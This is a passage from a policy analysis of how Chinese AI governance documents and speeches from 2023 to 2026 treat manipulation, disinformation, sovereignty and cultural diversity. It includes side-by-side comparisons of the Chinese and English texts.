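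China (2025) reprinted the Action Plan in Chinese and English in a submission to a UN commission. The Chinese version has none of the usual terms for public opinion (舆论), false information (虚假信息) or ideology (意识形态), so it gives no sign of a concern with opinion that is missing from the English. The English is less specific in one phrase of point 10. The Chinese calls for mechanisms to share "threat information" (威胁信息), a cybersecurity term for details of attacks, while the English refers to "the sharing of information" and then to safety risks and threats. The English preamble makes a stronger claim than the Chinese, saying that AI is an international public good rather than that it "can also be" one.

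The Action Plan also leaves out most other references to adversaries. It drops the Initiative's complaints about exclusive groups and coercive measures and its warning about terrorists, and calls only for lower "technology barriers". Point 10 does not even include the Chinese word for malicious use (恶用), which appears in the Initiative.

The same conference had taken a different approach a year earlier, when it issued the Shanghai Declaration on 4 July 2024, three days after the UN adopted China's resolution. The declaration promised to "jointly combat the use of AI to manipulate public opinion" and its use to spread disinformation. The Chinese version of this sentence is broader, condemning opinion manipulation and the spread of false information whether or not AI is used. The declaration also makes the effort subject to "international and domestic legal frameworks", which lets each government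 apply its own definition of false information. Unlike the Initiative, it does not tie manipulation to foreign interference.

### Did the need for consensus remove the language?

Negotiation explains some of what the UN resolution left out. Chinese diplomats wanted sovereignty language, Western delegates objected to the draft, and the final text omits that language. China could have forced a vote and perhaps won with the support of developing countries, but it would have lost American co-sponsorship and the claim to speak for the whole membership.

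It is less clear that negotiators removed anything about manipulation. Lynch quotes the draft's sentence on supplying AI to other countries, but quotes nothing from it about public opinion or disinformation. The Chinese mission may have left manipulation out of the draft before the talks began.

The need for consensus also doesn't explain why the July text lacks the American phrase "information integrity". The whole Assembly, including China, had accepted the phrase in March, so repeating it would probably have been easy. Chinese diplomats may have disliked its link to access to information, or thought it irrelevant to capacity-building. In either case, they would have left it out because of its content rather than as a concession.

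This explanation fails almost completely for the Action Plan. The plan was formally published by a conference with foreign guests, and China may have wanted a text that none of them would find awkward, although the 2024 declaration from the same conference did mention manipulation.

### Did China write for a different audience?

Much of the evidence fits the idea that China limited these texts to subjects that would appeal to developing countries. Before the negotiations, a spokeswoman for China's UN mission said AI had "not fully benefited the vast majority of developing countries", according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*. Fernando Marani of New York University told Lynch that China's message on the technology gap was "music to the ears of the global south".

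Chinese speeches at the UN show a similar emphasis. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) analysed 794 speeches by Chinese diplomats in 2024 and 2025 and counted the themes that appeared together with AI. Development accounted for 40% of these pairings, governance for 29%, security for 13% and criticism of the West for less than 2%. The study had no separate category for information or public opinion, so its figures show how China usually presents AI but not how often it discusses manipulation.

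In the spring of 2024, while promoting its AI resolution, China also proposed amendments to the Global Digital Compact, a broader UN agreement on digital technology. In one, it urged governments to "urgently eliminate and prevent" online wrongdoing, including "the dissemination of information that endangers national security" and the promotion of separatism and extremism. This wording is closer to domestic content control than anything in the Initiative, because it covers true information as well as false and applies whether or not a foreign actor is responsible. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch responded that governments should not be allowed to use security as a pretext for violating rights. The Rwandan and Swedish diplomats leading the talks left many of China's amendments out of their next draft.

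China was therefore willing to ask the UN for language on dangerous information. The Compact dealt with online content in general, so it was a more natural place for such a request than a resolution about training and infrastructure.

This explanation has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that poorer countries care less about manipulation, but Algeria, one of the resolution's first sponsors, warned the Security Council in December 2024 that "manipulated information can poison minds". A sentence on disinformation would not necessarily have deterred such governments, although one that let each state decide what counts as manipulation might have been more divisive. Second, the Shanghai Declaration addressed disinformation even though its audience was similar to the Action Plan's. This may be because the declaration set out principles while the Action Plan set out a programme of cooperation,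 but point 10 of the plan could easily have included a sentence on disinformation.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło argue that China is deliberately vague to win broad support while limiting scrutiny of its conduct at home, citing its silence on surveillance and algorithmic control. Counting themes cannot establish a motive. Still, critics could use a clause against manipulation to challenge Chinese influence operations, and China has little to gain from repeating it in every text.

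### Have China's priorities changed?

The move from the 2024 declaration to the 2025 Action Plan could mean that Beijing now cares less about manipulation. Yao's account of the following year, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives this some support. Yao finds that AI policy around the world now puts less emphasis on security and more on capacity-building and practical applications. But Yao still calls security risks a "bottom-line issue", and attributes part of the shift to Western governments, such as those of Britain and the United States, which renamed their AI safety institutes.

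Official statements are less clear about disinformation. In the UN Security Council's record of his December 2024 speech, Fu warns of misuse in general terms and does not mention disinformation. But Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło appear to quote the same speech as opposing the use of AI to "spread false information" and interfere in other countries' affairs. The official summary of Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu's September 2025 speech to the Council does not mention disinformation.

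Other evidence points to continuity. Fu (2024), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, told the Security Council that October that deepfakes were spreading disinformation and "tearing communities apart". He also rejected the use of a "technological edge" to violate other countries' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs. The English text of the speech keeps the idea of technological advantage, which is missing from the English text of the Initiative. Fu spoke three months after the UN resolution, so the resolution's omission of the subject did not mark a general retreat from it. At home, version 2.0 of the Framework, published two months after the Action Plan, kept its strong focus on content.

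The most direct evidence is China's submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development for a meeting in Geneva on 17 November 2025. It reproduces the Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration, the September 2024 plan and the Action Plan in Chinese and English. The full sovereignty clause, including its opposition to manipulating public opinion, appears in both languages, though the Chinese wording is sharper.

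The submission shows that the Action Plan had not replaced the Initiative. If Beijing had wanted to drop the clause quietly, it could have sent the commission only the Action Plan. Two months before the submission, Ma had credited the Initiative with "charting the course" for global AI governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The submission does not show that manipulation ranks high among China's concerns, because reprinting old documents takes little effort.

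## Chinese speeches at AI summits, from Bletchley in 2023 to Shanghai in 2026

Published accounts of the main Chinese speeches contain almost nothing about manipulation or disinformation, even though officials could raise subjects in a speech that other governments would not accept in a resolution. Xi Jinping came closest to the subject in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should not harm the world's civilisations and cultures.

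### Bletchley and the summits after it

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session of the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), a Xinhua report published by CGTN, says the Chinese delegation promoted the Initiative and called for people-oriented AI, stronger control of technological risks and more influence for developing countries. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that also attended, adds that Wu wanted AI to remain under human control. Neither account reports him mentioning disinformation, public opinion or sovereignty, but both are summaries and he may have said more.

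The delegation did offer to work with others on the Global Civilization Initiative, which Xi had proposed earlier that year. The initiative calls on countries to respect one another's cultures and not impose their own values or political models. Xi later developed that theme in Shanghai.

China also signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which directly addresses false content. The signatories noted risks from AI's ability to "manipulate content or generate deceptive content". They were especially concerned about the most capable models in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and where such models might amplify disinformation. They treated the danger as coming from what the technology can do, whoever uses it, and did not mention foreign interference or social order. Companies building the most powerful models were given a "particularly strong responsibility"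 for safety. The signatories also let each country classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, so China could sign without changing its rules on political content.

Nine days after the summit, China's ambassador in London went through the Initiative's principles in an article for The Times, *We will work with global community on AI* (Zheng, 2023). From the sovereignty clause, he kept the duty to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, but left out the opposition to manipulation and disinformation. The omission is curious because British readers would probably have found that part easier to accept than the part he kept. Lack of space doesn't fully explain it, since he kept later sentences from the next two principles, on military AI and on "ideological lines".

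China took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing represented Xi at the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the closing statement and the United States and Britain did not. The signatories promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", a phrase missing from China's own UN resolution. China has therefore been more willing to accept summit hosts' language on false information than to propose such language itself.

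Other Chinese speeches from this period dealt with competition and safety. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition" between countries, and Premier Li Qiang's call that July for a global governance framework. None of the official statements in the memo concerns manipulation or culture, but MIRI, an American group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, was looking for statements on safety.

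### Xi in Shanghai: control, security and culture

Xi had not spoken at the conference in person before. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that his fullest earlier remarks on AI came from Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of those. This time his audience included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General.

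In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) recommended that countries share AI technology openly, keep AI safe and under human control, protect the diversity of civilisations, and build a global governance system in which the UN plays an important role and poorer countries get help. He did not mention public opinion, false information, ideology or sovereignty. He addressed deliberate harm only by asking countries to prevent "abuses and malicious use".

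Foreign specialists paid most attention to the second recommendation. Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes that Chinese leaders used to put safety near the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. She links the change to the progress of Chinese models, which makes distant risks look closer and gives Beijing a reason to show that it shares foreign concerns.

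Xi also referred to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). The Framework uses the same Chinese word, 衍生, for its "derivative" risks, which include AI's effect on traditional views, so his wording could include changes in belief. It omits the Framework's middle category, risks from AI applications, where TC260 first placed cognitive risks. But a keynote speech need not list every category, and he may have meant the two terms to cover all of them.

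In the same passage, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above another's. In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, an Associated Press report, Ng and Chan (2026) call this a longstanding Chinese complaint and link it to American restrictions on technology exports. Critics could make the same complaint about China, whose own content rules invoke national security. Chinese officials could reply that Xi was talking about relations between states, while content rules apply at home. That distinction is harder to maintain when a foreign company wants to offer a chatbot in China, because the content rules then also restrict trade.

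The third recommendation comes closest to China's domestic concern with belief. Xi said that AI should not "erode or undermine the diversity of world civilizations" or the distinctiveness of each country's culture, and that humanity's common values should shape the values of AI. He attributed the harm to "AI development and its application", which could mean an American company, a Chinese one or the technology in general. He wanted to protect civilisations and national cultures, and did not mention the individual's ability to judge what is true. He said that "we" should act, but gave nobody the job of deciding what the common values are or whether a model has violated them.

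### The speech in Chinese and English

The Chinese version of Xi's speech is no harsher about manipulation than the English version, though the translators softened or flattened a few politically loaded phrases.

The most important phrase is "humanity's common values" (全人类共同价值). It is a fixed political term in Chinese, though in English it sounds like a general appeal to what people share. The Initiative lists these values as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom, but each country can define democracy and freedom for itself. Chinese officials prefer the phrase to "universal values", which the Party associates with Western liberalism.

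Near the end, Xi says he hopes AI will become a powerful "positive energy" (正能量) for human welfare. The English version translates this as "a mighty force". People in China use the Chinese expression for anything uplifting, but internet regulators also use it for content they want platforms to promote. The English version also omits "Chinese solutions" (中国方案) from Xi's list of China's contributions. These changes make the speech sound less like a Party document, but the translator may only have wanted natural English.

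Xi also brought back the Chinese term for malicious use (恶用), which is missing from the Action Plan's point on safety, but he did not connect it to information.

### How culture can stand in for ideology

An AI model's training text and the developers who correct its answers both shape the assumptions it reflects. When people ask it about family, religion or government, its replies contain some of those assumptions. Over millions of conversations, a foreign model could gradually change what a society takes for granted, even if nobody intended it to and every factual claim was correct.

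This becomes an ideological issue because the diversity of civilisations includes diversity of political systems. If a foreign chatbot tells a user in a one-party state that a legitimate government needs competitive elections, the state could object on grounds of ideological security that the answer challenges the ruling party, or on grounds of civilisational diversity that it imposes one culture's values on another. The second objection is easier to make abroad because it offers every country the same protection and doesn't require foreigners to defend the Communist Party. It also requires no proof of lying or of a hostile campaign, so it could cover more speech than the sovereignty clause.

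A Foreign Ministry official came closer to this argument the following month, though Xi had not made it himself. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, a speech to a UN dialogue in Xi'an, Sun (2026) repeated Xi's four recommendations and added, on civilisation, that AI must "fully respect the sovereignty of all countries" and help different "social systems" communicate. Both terms come from the sovereignty clause. Sun did not say that AI should avoid criticising governments, and helping political systems understand each other is a different aim from shielding them from criticism.

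A simpler explanation is that Xi and Sun were responding to a real weakness of models trained largely on English text. Sun said that China helps countries build models in their own languages, and mentioned practical obstacles such as the shortage of digital text. He also said that AI should not reflect only one region's civilisation, a view that a government could hold without fearing dissent.

Both explanations may be right. A government that wants better chatbots in Swahili can support the same sentence as one that wants chatbots to give fewer embarrassing answers about its leaders, which makes the sentence useful in diplomacy. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks Washington will dismiss such lines but is not their intended audience. She expects China's offers to matter more in countries without leading AI companies, which make up most of the world.

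Costigan also gives an example that helps separate the two explanations. Taiwan is developing a language model based on Taiwanese government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, to reduce its dependence on Chinese data and models. If Beijing's main concern were that imported AI neglects local culture, it should welcome this project, which Costigan finds hard to imagine.

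Her objection is a prediction, and she cites no Chinese statement about the model. Beijing could reply that Taiwan is part of China, so it is not one of the countries whose cultures Xi was defending. But this reply largely concedes her point, because it makes protection depend on whether Beijing recognises a state, however distinctive the culture. The principle also relies on governments to apply it, so it would give little help to a minority whose own government discourages its language.

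The theme of values continued after the speech in Yao's (2026) *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, which analyzes the conference chair's official statement along four dimensions and lists AI's "value orientation" first.

### Human judgment in the Party's theory journal

Arcesati also points to a concern that Xi left out. She describes an essay published in *Qiushi*, the Party's top theory journal, the day before his speech. If the essay is taken at face value, she argues, the Party may be moving towards a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment, subjectivity and power. She does not give the title, but her description fits *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let technology always be a tool of humans"), published under the pen name Wen Ping, though *Qiushi* dated that essay 15 July, two days before the speech.

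Wen asks whether people will give up independent judgment and submit to algorithms, and how they will tell real content from equally convincing fabrications. A deeper danger, in Wen's view, is that AI will decide who receives information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question it. People would then become "data nodes" and lose their standing as the ones who think and choose. Wen recommends clearer laws, ethics reviews throughout a product's life, accountability for companies, and education on how recommendation algorithms influence people.

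This concern is much more personal than the one in the sovereignty clause. Wen wants to protect the individual mind, and the threat comes from opaque algorithms and people who overrate them, rather than from a foreign government. The essay is closer to the Framework's warnings about information cocoons and declining capacity for independent learning. But Wen does blame the worship of technology on "Western instrumental rationalism", the habit of judging everything by efficiency, and answers it with Marx and with Confucius and other Chinese classics.

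In the essay, Wen also calls for "value guidance" (价值引导) alongside legal constraints, so the authorities would protect people's independent judgment partly by steering their values. Wen worries about people who defer to algorithms but does not consider whether censorship also weakens judgment.

The essay quotes Xi's 8 July speech to scientists, in which he said AI's "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly evident. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". In Shanghai nine days later, Xi called AI a "trusted tool for humanity", which resembles Wen's title, and said it must always remain under human control. He did not explain that this control might include people's control over their own thinking. MIRI took his remarks as a warning that AI could escape human control, which is the most natural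 reading for a foreign audience.

Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she finds it unclear whether the leadership shares the specific worries of foreign safety researchers. One essay under a pen name cannot settle that, but it shows that Party writers discuss threats to judgment at home in terms that would make sense to many foreigners, and that Xi could have used such language but did not.

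### The other documents of July 2026

Chinese agencies released several proposals on the day of Xi's speech. Although the CAC is the regulator most concerned with information content at home, its proposal dealt mainly with making AI agents from different countries and companies work together. According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), the proposal covers identification, communication rules, shared infrastructure, cybersecurity and data transfers, and includes a call for respect for human dignity. CADE's summary includes nothing on disinformation or public opinion. Costigan notes that the CAC devoted a section to "respecting diverse governance models", which would suit a government that wants to keep its own content rules.

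The ethics action plan, prepared under the guidance of China's industry ministry, takes a similar approach. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes the plan's provisions for ethical oversight, research on explaining AI decisions and reducing bias, and extra safeguards for groups such as children and older people. The plan would also add AI ethics to China's national curriculum, which could help people judge AI-generated information. Like the CAC's initiative, it allows countries to govern AI according to their own circumstances.

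The treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a stronger test of what China wants to say, because the countries that joined were unlikely to object to language on sovereignty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July.

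Magliveras, a professor of international law, lists the purposes and functions set out in the WAICO treaty (2026). Members agree to make AI available to all, cooperate without discrimination, close the gap between richer and poorer countries, and address risks together. They limit WAICO to civilian AI. None of the purposes or functions he lists concerns manipulation, disinformation or culture. Western resistance helps explain why the UN resolution lacks sovereignty language, but it cannot explain why these subjects are missing here.

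Founding treaties are usually general, however, and WAICO's members could add more later. Its functions include coordinating countries' governance rules and technical standards. Its council must seek consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails, and Magliveras thinks it could eventually produce binding rules. A rule against AI that interferes in other countries' politics might pass more easily there than in the General Assembly, but it would bind few of the countries where the leading foreign models are made.

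### Digital sovereignty at the UN

Three days after Xi's speech, UN members began the first full meeting of a new body on information technology and international security. China had earlier co-sponsored a code of conduct at the UN, which made the meeting a natural place to raise manipulation.

China's submission, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), identifies the main dangers as cyberattacks on infrastructure, broken supply chains and countries that seek technological dominance. It does not mention disinformation, public opinion or culture. It repeats the principle of non-interference in internal affairs, but applies it to cyberspace in general.

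*China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents "digital sovereignty" as a successor to China's principle of cyber sovereignty. The ministry says each country may choose its own path for developing AI, and its own AI products and services, according to its national conditions. It adds that companies should not take over governments' role in governing the internet.

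This right is useful to a developing country under pressure to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. A government could also use it to keep out a chatbot whose answers it dislikes, without accusing anyone of manipulation. It would not have to show that the answers were false or that a foreign state was behind them.
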